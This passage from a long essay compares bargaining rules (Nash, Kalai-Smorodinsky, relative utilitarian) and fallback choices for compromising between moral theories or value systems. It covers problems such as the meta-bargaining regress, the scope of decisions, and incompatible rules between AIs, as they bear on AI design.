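Newberry and Ord explain this tendency with a picture. Options with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights and on the exchange rate between the parties' utilities. The winner is the first option such a line touches as it slides inwards from beyond all the options. If the frontier is a straight edge, the line touches one end first, unless the slopes match and every point on the edge ties. Treutlein states more formally that maximizing a sum picks out a single point or a flat stretch of the frontier.

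An option inside the straight edge can never win on weighted total. If a project is worth 0.57 to both P and Q, for example, either X or Y has a higher weighted total at any weights. The project does have a higher Nash product (0.325) than X (0.3) or Y (0), so it wins under the Nash rule if the agent can't use lotteries. If she can, a 59% chance of X and a 41% chance of Y is worth about 0.59 to each party, so the project drops out under every rule. Part of the apparent difference between products and sums therefore comes from whether lotteries count as options.

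Straight edges also arise without lotteries. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that one donor's money is small compared with what the world already spends on a cause, so doubling the donation should do about twice the good. If moving the first dollar from one charity to another is worthwhile, so is moving the last, which is why maximizing a sum gives Jane's whole fortune to one charity.

If returns diminish, maximizing a weighted sum no longer leads to extreme allocations. Suppose each of two theories values only its own charity, and values it at the square root of the fraction of the budget it receives. With weights of 60% and 40%, the weighted sum is largest when the first charity gets 69% of the money and the second gets 31%. If the first charity had everything, moving 1% of the budget to the second would lose the first theory only 0.5% of its best result, while the second theory would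 gain 10% of its best result.

Treutlein describes the same effect in his model of cooperation, where a party that has been optimizing purely for its own values can, at the margin, help others while giving up almost nothing. He adds that this doesn't guarantee much trade, because a sharply bent frontier may leave the parties very little to gain.

The size of the decision therefore affects whether maximizing a sum produces a compromise. A small donor faces a nearly straight frontier. An AI dividing most of the world's resources would probably face a curved one under many value systems, because the first billion dollars spent on a cause usually does more than the thousandth billion. But if a value system's goal is as many happy minds as possible, the value it assigns to resources may be proportional to their amount at any scale. The frontier between two such systems with different definitions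 of happiness would be straight, and maximizing a sum would give one of them everything.

### Adding a middle option

Including V as an option changes the result more than any choice of rule or fallback. With inaction as the fallback and equal weights, all three rules select V with certainty. V gives both parties the same fraction of their best result. Its Nash product is 0.64, compared with 0.357 for the best lottery between X and Y, and its total is 1.6, compared with 1.3 for X.

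If the fallback is the lottery over who decides, the parties still start from a coin toss between X and Y, since V is nobody's favourite. The Nash and relative utilitarian rules choose V again. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives V about a 95% chance and Y about 5%, because V alone would give P 83% of its largest acceptable gain and Q only 67%. If the largest gains are measured over all options, Y's chance is about 8%. If the fallback is instead the status quo, worth 0.2 to P and 0.5 to Q, Kalai-Smorodinsky gives Y an 11% chance, and the other two rules still choose V.

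V also raises the weight P needs to get X for certain under two of the rules. The table gives these weights when the fallback is inaction. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule here is the weighted version that makes the parties' fractions proportional to their weights.

| Rule | Without V | With V |
|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarian | 41% | 71% |
| Nash | 70% | 89% |
| Weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky | 77% | 77% |

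V doesn't affect the weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky result here because that rule depends only on whether X gives the parties fractions in the right ratio. With V available, the relative utilitarian rule switches from V to X at 71%. The Nash rule starts giving X some probability at that point and selects it with certainty at 89%.

The bargaining rule determines how good a middle option must be to get chosen. Suppose the option is worth the same amount to P and Q, who have equal weight, and the fallback is inaction. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule chooses it once its value exceeds that of the best even-handed lottery, about 0.59. The Nash and relative utilitarian rules choose it outright only if it is worth at least 0.65. Between those values, the Nash rule chooses a lottery between the middle option and X, and the relative utilitarian rule chooses X.

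In the more symmetrical case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a middle option is worth 0.7 to both theories, and each theory's favourite is worth 1 to it and nothing to the other. With the worst outcomes as the fallback, the middle option wins under the Nash rule for weights from 0.3 to 0.7. The upper limit is the weight above which it becomes worthwhile to shift a small probability from the middle option to the first theory's favourite. The first theory gains 0.3 for every 0.7 that the second loses. Because both start from 0.7, the shift is worthwhile only if 0.3*p* > 0.7(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first theory's weight, which means that *p* > 0.7.

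The relative utilitarian rule chooses the middle option over the same range, but the two rules differ beyond it. At a weight of 0.8, the relative utilitarian rule chooses the first theory's favourite option with certainty, while the Nash rule gives that option a one-third chance and the middle option two thirds. The Nash rule never chooses the first theory's favourite with certainty, because that would leave the second theory at its fallback.

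Using the lottery as the fallback narrows the range of weights in which the middle option wins alone to between about 44% and 56%. If the first theory has 60% of the weight, the lottery is worth 0.6 to it, so the middle option offers it a gain of only 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the second theory. The Nash rule reduces this difference by adding a 12% chance of the first theory's favourite option. So the fallback that best protects each party's fair chance can make the bargain slightly less likely to settle on the middle option alone.

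An agent who chooses an option that no theory ranks first knows that, if one of the theories is true, she isn't doing what she ideally ought to do. Some people may find this odd, but knowingly choosing second best can be sensible. Kaczmarek and colleagues recall a puzzle in which it plainly is. A hundred miners are together in one of two shafts, with even odds, and both shafts are about to flood. Blocking the shaft they are in saves them all, blocking the other drowns them all, and blocking neither kills ten. Blocking neither is certain not to be the best act, but blocking either shaft would be reckless. The uncertainty in the puzzle is about facts, so the example doesn't prove that moral uncertainty works the same way.

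### Is a lottery a compromise?

From inaction, Kalai-Smorodinsky gives P and Q a lottery that is worth 0.59 to each of them before the draw. Afterwards, either P has 1 and Q has 0.3, or P has 0 and Q has 1. The parties have compromised on the odds, but either result is a corner, where one party gets its best outcome. Newberry and Ord similarly remark that the virtues of voting by chance may seem less compelling afterwards if an option that almost everyone shunned has won.

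If each theory values donations in strict proportion to their size, the Nash rule gives the same score to splitting a budget and to tossing a coin for all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor, James, who is torn between a charity for the poor and one for animals. If he has 60% credence in the theory that favours the poor, and the fallback is each theory's worst outcome, the rule allows him either to split the money 60 to 40 or to toss a weighted coin that leaves one charity with nothing.

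Most people who want to split would reject the coin, so the Nash rule seems to support their choice for the wrong reason. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see two possible explanations. Under the theories, value may not be strictly proportional to money, in which case a weighted sum can recommend splitting too. Or splitting may be no better than giving everything to one charity, even if it feels attractive. Either way, the desire to split doesn't support bargaining.

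One reply is that if a thousand donors like James each tossed a weighted coin, the poor would nearly always get between 57% and 63% of the total, so the donors would together have split the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reject this reply because it uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem among donors. They would rather settle first what one agent should do. The reply also doesn't help an agent who makes a single enormous decision, since there are no other tosses to average out.

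Lloyd's treatment of cases like James's supports a different answer. He assumes only that neither theory is risk-loving, so a sure donation is at least as good as a gamble with the same expected donation. Splitting is then never worse than flipping a coin on either theory, and it is better on any theory that is even slightly averse to risk. An agent could therefore break ties in favour of splitting without making any party worse off.

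Kaczmarek and colleagues' market approach includes such a tie-break. Neither representative would gain from tossing a coin for the whole budget, so they have no reason to agree to it and the money stays divided.

None of these replies explains why splitting would be better if both theories were neutral about risk. Neither theory would then prefer the split, so the preference must be James's own. Perhaps he believes each theory should get some actual result, as well as a chance of one. He may be right, but that is a view about fairness between theories that the bargain doesn't include. This is less of a problem for people's extrapolated values. Many people are averse to risk when the stakes are high, and if extrapolation preserves this aversion, their utilities will already favour a sure division.

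A designer who wants a compromise in outcomes could look at the least each party might end up with after any random draw. For the coin toss between X and Y, this is 0 for P and 0.3 for Q. For the divided budget it is 0.5 and 0.65, and for V it is 0.8 each. Where nothing can be divided, repeating the choice can also provide some compromise. If P and Q faced the same choice a hundred times, they could agree on X for 59 of them and Y for the other 41, but only if they settled all hundred in one bargain.

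### How much to settle at once

Jenny's two decisions show how much this can matter. The table gives Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's values for each package, first under total utilitarianism and then under common-sense morality.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

With equal credences and the worst outcomes as the fallback, Jenny tosses two coins under the Nash rule if she bargains over the decisions separately, and chooses the compromise package if she bargains over them together. The coins give each package a 25% chance, including the one where she kills someone and gives the money to the homeless, which is worth −9 to both theories. The expected result of the coin tosses is worth 0 to both. The compromise package is worth 9 to both, and it would win the joint bargain even if one theory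 had only 5% of her credence.

The improvement comes from the difference in stakes. For each theory, the stakes are 19 times as high in one decision as in the other, and the joint bargain selects each theory's preferred option in its higher-stakes decision. This puts the outcome 19/20 of the way from that theory's worst package to its best. If the stakes were only twice as high, the outcome would be two thirds of the way. If both decisions had equal stakes for both theories, it would be halfway, no better than the average result of the coin flips.

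Scope can matter even more under the relative utilitarian rule. Suppose Jenny has 60% credence in total utilitarianism and rescales the theories for each decision. If she considers the two decisions separately, she follows total utilitarianism in both, killing one person and funding work on extinction risk, which is a corner solution. The compromise package scores 0.95 and the corner solution 0.6 when she considers the decisions together. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that the rescaled version of expected choiceworthiness also has this problem, and cite an unpublished manuscript by Lloyd.

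Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Nobody can work out a bargain over a lifetime of choices, so a usable theory has to give roughly the same answers when applied to smaller sets of choices. No way of dividing up those choices is privileged, so the answers should also agree across a wide variety of divisions. The Nash rule fails this requirement in Jenny's case, and any smaller set she picks looks arbitrary.

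Defenders have offered several replies. Plant says the problem is a reminder that decisions are complicated in practice, even for someone with no moral doubts. Newberry and Ord recommend common sense, and would use the parliament for decisions with well-defined options and real moral stakes. Both replies are reasonable advice, but neither helps Jenny determine whether she faces one decision or two.

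Plant also suggests how theories could trade without listing every future choice. The permissive theory could give up meat tonight and ask for something later, perhaps more charity work. Since it has more credence, it could instead refuse to trade and insist on meat, but Plant expects this to be rare, because the other theory would then be uncooperative when its help mattered. It is hard to judge how much a favour is worth. The agent would also have to keep track of who owes whom, as friends roughly do, because the imaginary representatives have no memory of their own.

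In the most developed reply, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that the bargain should include every plan the agent can decide on now. They call this decisionism and base it on work by the philosopher Brian Hedden. Their reason is that a theory of moral uncertainty is for someone trying to decide what to do. On this view, Jenny faces one choice among four packages and should pick the compromise, and she avoids the unmanageable lifelong bargain.

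This gives Jenny a principled boundary, but it has odd consequences. If she learns about the donation only tomorrow, she may have to toss a coin today to decide whether to kill someone. Two people with the same credences and opportunities can also get different instructions because one is better at planning. Kaczmarek and colleagues don't define exactly what being able to decide on something means, and say they are only "cautiously optimistic" that the details will work out.

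Under decisionism, an AI that could settle on a policy for the whole economy over several centuries would have to put all of it into one bargain. That bargain would contain many issues on which the stakes differ between value systems, and so many trades like Jenny's. Middle packages would be easier to find, and the choice of rule and fallback would matter less wherever they existed. The large bargain wouldn't help parties who disagree about a single issue that matters more to both of them than everything else combined, because neither has anything to offer in exchange.

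A large plan also depends on promises being kept. Suppose Jenny agrees to the compromise package and lets the two die, but becomes 90% confident in common-sense morality before she donates the money. If she bargains again over the donation alone, the homeless have a 90% chance of getting the money, and total utilitarianism gets very little in return for its concession. If she keeps to the plan, she gives a million dollars to a cause favoured by a theory she now thinks is probably false.

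Treutlein avoids this difficulty in his model by assuming that the parties commit once and don't change the compromise as they learn more about their situation. He presents this as a simplification, and it is a large one for a plan that lasts centuries. An AI that reopened the bargain whenever the weights changed would gradually lose the trades that made a large bargain attractive. If it never reopened the bargain, it would be acting centuries later on weights estimated at the start. It could try to include responses to new evidence in the plan, but the value systems would then have to agree in advance on what counts as evidence against them.

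## When the value systems disagree about the rule or the fallback

Both moral theories and people can disagree about how to resolve disagreements, as Cederborg notes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. Total utilitarians, for example, would probably favour a bargaining rule that adds up utilities, while someone who cares most about fair treatment might want each party to have an equal chance of getting its way. A designer who chooses a rule for such parties therefore favours some of their views over others before the bargaining starts.

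P and Q have reason to disagree even if neither values procedure for its own sake. P favors the relative utilitarian rule with inaction as the fallback, because that guarantees X. Q prefers the lottery over who decides as the fallback, because that raises its utility from 0.3 to 0.65.

The designer could let P and Q bargain over these two procedures, but that bargain needs a procedure too. If the designer adds up utilities on their original scale, P's proposal wins by 1.3 to 1.15. If the designer tosses a coin between the proposals, X gets a 75% chance. P prefers the first method and Q the second, so they still disagree, now over whether X's chance should be 100% or 75% instead of 100% or 50%.

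Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argues that designers of AI systems face this problem in general. When people disagree about which moral decisions an AI should make, and about which methods would produce those decisions, designers should avoid arbitrary choices. But people can disagree in the same way about any method for avoiding them. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have proposed places to stop a similar regress. Robinson finds these either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and proposes a new strategy.

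### Letting the parties bargain over rules

In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), the economist Eric van Damme modeled the choice of rule as a game. Each of two parties names a bargaining rule and demands what that rule would give it. If the demands are incompatible, the game removes every outcome that gives either party more than it demanded. The parties then apply their rules to the remaining outcomes to get new demands, and the process repeats.

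Suppose inaction is the fallback, P names the Nash rule and Q names Kalai-Smorodinsky. P demands 0.71 and Q demands 0.59, which can't both be met. The first round of striking out lowers Q's largest possible gain, so Kalai-Smorodinsky now gives Q only 0.54. Q's demand then falls to 0.52 and 0.51, approaching 0.50. P's demand stays at 0.71 because the Nash solution doesn't change when unchosen options are removed. The parties therefore end up at the Nash solution, though only P named that rule.

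More generally, Van Damme proved that only the Nash rule is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem, meaning that if both parties name it, neither can gain by naming another. The proof covers two parties and rules that satisfy Pareto optimality, scale invariance, symmetry and risk sensitivity (a party doesn't lose when its opponent becomes more risk-averse). Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, reached the same conclusion with a different game that allows every bargaining rule and any number of parties.

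However, van Damme's game can waste utility. Suppose it also admitted the relative utilitarian rule, and P named that rule while Q named Kalai-Smorodinsky. P would start by demanding 1 and Q by demanding 0.59. In the next round, both would lower their demands, P to 0.59 and Q to 0.46. These demands are compatible, so the game would end, although Q could have had 0.59 without reducing P's utility. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that the game can end off the Pareto frontier and modified it without changing van Damme's conclusion.

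Other modifications do change the conclusion. The economist Youngsub Chun altered the game so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is an equilibrium in every problem. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) fixes some flaws in Chun's version and keeps that result. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* contains a variant in which only the egalitarian rule survives. That rule gives the parties equal gains in utility, so it needs a common unit of utility, which value systems lack.

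Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, instead raise the fallback step by step until it reaches the Pareto frontier. One way is to start each round from what the two proposals have in common. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky proposals both give P at least 0.59 and Q at least 0.50. If that becomes the new fallback, both rules recommend a 65% chance of X, which ends the dispute after one round. Van Damme's game gives 71%. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, propose another procedure, which arrives at the Nash solution when the parties start from two mirror-image ideas of equality.

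Models in which the parties negotiate directly have the same problem. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014), two players can revise their claims or make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The outcome is the Nash solution if the model allows no revisions and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if it allows all of them. In *Compromise by "multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026), players take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose, which leads to a different compromise rule. A designer can therefore find a reasonable-looking game to support any of several rules, so choosing the game is as contentious as choosing the rule.

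Van Damme's game also assumes that the parties agree on the fallback. Suppose both use the Nash rule, but P measures gains relative to inaction and Q measures them relative to the status quo, which is worth 0.2 to P and 0.5 to Q. P then demands 0.71 and Q demands 0.68. Removing the larger claims doesn't change either demand, because the Nash rule ignores unchosen options. The game therefore never reaches a deal, and the parties are left with the fallback they disagree about.

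### Choosing the most salient rule

Another way to end the regress is to pick the rule that everyone would expect everyone else to pick. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point. Two people who have to meet in a city without arranging a place might both go to the main station, even if neither likes it.

Treutlein applies this idea to agents in parts of the universe that can't affect each other. They might still cooperate if they reason alike, since an agent that compromises has evidence that similar agents elsewhere are compromising too. In his example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend some of it on the other's values. Alice's utility is the amount spent on her values, while spending on Bob's has diminishing returns. If they spend everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. The Nash solution has each of them spend about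 1.85 units on Bob's values, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.8. Because they can't discuss the terms, each has to work this out alone and trust that the other is using the same rule.

Treutlein proves that when the frontiers are smooth, such agents reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities. This leaves open how to choose the weights. Rescaling the utilities to equal variance would determine them, but it can leave an agent worse off than with no deal, so Treutlein prefers to pick the outcome with a bargaining rule and derive the weights from that outcome.

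Treutlein thinks the Nash rule is the one distant agents are most likely to converge on, because it has a simple formula and several independent sets of axioms support it. One set, from the economist Terje Lensberg, requires that if some parties' results are fixed and the others renegotiate among themselves, they reach the same deal again. Treutlein reports that Google Scholar searches returned more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on Kalai-Smorodinsky. He concedes that this may partly be because Nash is famous and his solution came first.

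The argument is reasonable for agents who must coordinate without talking. It is much weaker for a single designer who computes the whole bargain, because that designer has nobody to coordinate with, and a rule's popularity among economists is little evidence that it is fair to Q. Salience would matter more if several developers were building AIs separately and wanted them to be compatible.

Treutlein also leaves the choice of fallback for future work. He considers using the outcome in which all agents pursue only their own values, or one in which they choose threats to strengthen their positions. The first has an unexpected drawback, because two agents who cooperate may leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Treutlein shows that in some cases no deal can both leave everyone at least as well off as under this fallback and keep every subgroup from breaking away to make a better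 deal of its own.

### Deriving the fallback from the options

The parties would have one less thing to argue about if the list of options determined the fallback. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) begins with two roommates who share the only available apartment in town and have to agree about cleaning, music and guests. If they fail to agree, they will still live together, but nobody can say in advance how. They therefore have no obvious fallback from which to measure gains.

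Vartiainen's solution picks a pair of outcomes, a deal *s* and a reference outcome *r*. The pair must maximize

(s₁ − r₁) × (s₂ − r₂)

among all the available pairs in which *s* is at least as good as *r* for both parties. This is the Nash product, but with the fallback chosen by the same calculation as the deal. Vartiainen extends Nash's four axioms to pairs of outcomes and proves that only this solution satisfies them. For P and Q, the reference outcome is nothing and the deal is a 71% chance of X, the same as when the designer chooses inaction as the fallback.

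This settles the fallback, but the dispute over the rule returns. Vartiainen shows that a version of Kalai-Smorodinsky also qualifies without the extended independence axiom, and that a version that maximizes the difference between the sums qualifies without scale invariance. For P and Q, the first gives X a 59% chance and the second gives it a 100% chance. *Bargaining with endogenous disagreement* provides two sets of axioms for the Kalai-Smorodinsky version.

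The method also makes the deal depend on outcomes nobody wants. If we add a disaster worth −1 to both parties, it becomes the reference outcome and the chance of X rises to 93%. If X and Y are the only options, so that the parties can't end up with nothing, the method gives no answer, because no available outcome is better than another for both parties.

Hostile value systems are a more serious problem. Suppose again that the faction that wants hell for everyone else has 1% of the weight, with the same utilities as before. With the weights as exponents, the product is largest when the reference outcome is an almost even chance of hell and the deal gives the faction all the resources. Maximizing the product in effect selects the most effective threat, even though neither party has made one.

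### Following the regress to a fixed point

The regress might do no harm if the answers at successive levels got closer together. Suppose a person is torn between a 50% and a 100% chance of X. She gives equal credence to two views about how to handle such conflicts. On the first, she should take the average, 75%, and on the second, the point halfway between the average and the lower figure, 62.5%. She applies the same two views to this smaller disagreement and gets about 69% and 66%. If she continues, both figures converge on about 67%, so she can act on that without deciding which view is right.

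Convergence of this kind is guaranteed under fairly demanding conditions. The person must give credence to only a finite number of views, and each view must produce an answer in every case, vary smoothly with the figures, and apply in the same way at every level. Most importantly, each view must compromise, so that its answer lies strictly between the conflicting answers it is applied to.

P and Q don't meet the last condition. P's rule selects P's proposal at every level, as long as the utilities keep their original scale, while Q's rule tosses a coin between the two proposals. Q's answer therefore gives X a probability of 50% at the first level, 75% at the second, 87.5% at the third and about 94% at the fourth. The regress has a fixed point at X for certain, which is P's favourite. Q loses everything it was arguing for because its idea of fairness includes being fair to P's idea of fairness.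 If Q also refused to compromise, the answers would never converge.

This makes a fixed point more promising for one person's doubts about method than for parties with settled views. A person who is unsure whether to average can reasonably compromise between the options. A value system that is bargaining has no such doubts and does better the less it compromises.

### When parties apply different rules anyway

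A single designer can impose a rule, but if two developers build AIs that follow different rules, nobody may be able to impose one on both. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this kind of disagreement with small learning systems in simple games where the players had to coordinate but wanted different outcomes.

In one game, two players repeatedly choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing if they choose differently.

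| Both choose | Worth to player 1 | Worth to player 2 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| According to a shared coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Bach has the largest sum, Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player, and the coin toss has the largest product. A player trained to maximize the sum will keep choosing Bach, while one trained to help the worse-off player will keep choosing Stravinsky. Both then get nothing, although each would have got at least 1 if they had shared either rule.

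In a second game, played on a grid, two players could collect one kind of coin only by moving onto it together. Doing so gave the largest total payoff but benefited one player more. The other player could sometimes take a different coin alone, which a rule based on equality would allow as compensation. Some learners used a form of tit-for-tat, in which they learned to cooperate according to a chosen rule and punish departures from it. If the players' rules differed, one player's fair compensation could look to the other like cheating.

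Stastny and colleagues found that standard algorithms for learning to cooperate failed in such games when the players had learned incompatible rules. They then gave each player a set of acceptable rules, so that two players could cooperate if their sets overlapped. This significantly increased cooperation but couldn't eliminate failure. A player that accepts few rules will often fail to reach agreement, while one that accepts many is easy to exploit, because its opponent can insist on its own favorite among them.

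These systems were tiny by 2026 standards, and the experiments provide little evidence about what a capable AI would do after recognizing the problem. But the trade-off doesn't depend on the systems' ability. Q was exploitable in the same way when it compromised at every level of the regress.

### Making failure less costly

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group whose members contributed to those experiments, has since looked for improvements that don't require the parties to agree on a rule. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents make the same demands as before, but a clash between those demands does less damage.

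For example, two AIs might agree to simulate a war if they can't reach a deal, and then accept the result instead of fighting. Another method is to give an AI a surrogate goal, something it cares about slightly more than its original goal, so that anyone threatening the AI will target the surrogate. If they carry out the threat, the original goal is unharmed.

Suppose P and Q are separate AIs, P insists on X for certain, and Q insists on a coin toss between X and Y. If neither gives way, both get 0. They could agree in advance that if they clash, each will get what it would have got by conceding, which is 0.5 for P and 0.3 for Q. A lottery with a 50% chance of X, a 15% chance of Y and a 35% chance of nothing gives them these amounts. They still disagree about what is fair, and both could still do better, but they lose much less from the clash. DiGiovanni describes a 2024 result, obtained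 with colleagues, that provides this level of protection under certain conditions.

The conditions matter because an agent that expects a clash to do little harm may demand more. If Q suspects that P would have asked for less without the agreement, Q has a reason to refuse it. The agents therefore need a way to verify that taking part won't make the other side demand more. They also have to choose among safe improvements, some of which favour P and others Q. DiGiovanni calls this the selection problem, and it is a milder form of the original dispute. The 2024 result deals with these difficulties by assuming, among other things, that the agents commit at the same time and can check how each would have responded to other commitments.

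Most of this theory is unnecessary when one designer computes the whole bargain, because the value systems can't fight, commit to demands or refuse the result. But the designer can still use the theory's distinction between the fallback used in the calculation and what happens if the calculation fails. If doing nothing would let a disaster happen, the designer could measure the parties' gains relative to inaction, yet program the AI to prevent the disaster if it finds no deal. This would leave the parties' bargaining strength unchanged and make a failure less harmful, provided every party prefers preventing the disaster. The full theory would become relevant if the finished AI later had to deal with another AI built around a different bargain.

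### Acting where the rules agree

A designer who can't justify one rule and one fallback can still compute the results for several of each. Some decisions will come out the same way every time, so the dispute over procedure doesn't affect them.

For P and Q, leaving ties aside, the earlier combinations of rule and fallback all rule out doing nothing, but the chance they give X ranges from 46% to 100%. That spread of 54 percentage points comes from the designer's choice of rule and fallback. If project V, worth 0.8 to each party, becomes available, every combination gives it at least an 89% chance. P's utility then varies by only about 0.09 across the combinations, compared with 0.54 before, and Q's by 0.02 instead of 0.38. The designer could therefore choose V with little concern that the result depends on the rule and fallback.

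When resources can be divided, a designer can allocate the share that isn't in dispute. The weighted rules and fallbacks give between 60% and 100% of Jane's fortune to deworming, so she could donate 60% now and keep the rest while she thinks. This applies Yudkowsky's policy on contested matters to procedures instead of wishes, and it has the same weakness, which is that waiting isn't always neutral. Jane loses little by waiting, but delay matters when a storm is about to hit the flood barrier.

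The designer should also vary the utilities and weights. Modest errors in Q's value for X can move the Nash solution almost as far as changing the fallback does, so a spread calculated from one set of utilities would make the result look more secure than it is.

The list of rules and fallbacks is also open to dispute. A designer can reduce the spread by leaving out an inconvenient rule, and a party can widen it by insisting on an eccentric one. Stastny and colleagues suggest a modest filter. If one available outcome is worth 15 to one player and 10 to the other, and a second is worth 1 and 11, no rule that treats the players impartially will choose the second. But their comparison puts both players' values on a common scale, and without one, fewer outcomes are clearly unreasonable.

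The rules can also agree because they share a mistake. All the rules considered here take the parties' preferences as given, so if the fallback is a lottery over who decides, a party that threatens enough harm wins some concession under every rule. Publishing the list of rules before computing any results would make the list harder to rig, but it wouldn't correct an assumption that all the rules share.

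The method also doesn't settle what to do when the spread is wide and the decision can't wait. The designer could take the midpoint for P and Q, a 73% chance of X, but that would just add another rule to the list. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) finds that people have said little to justify choosing one kind of solution to moral disagreement over another, and argues for framing the choice in terms of moral risk. The designer might then ask which mistake would be worse. Q would lose 0.35 if the designer chose X when the coin toss was right, and P would lose 0.5 if the designer tossed the coin when X was right. To compare these losses, the designer would need an exchange rate between P's utilities and Q's.
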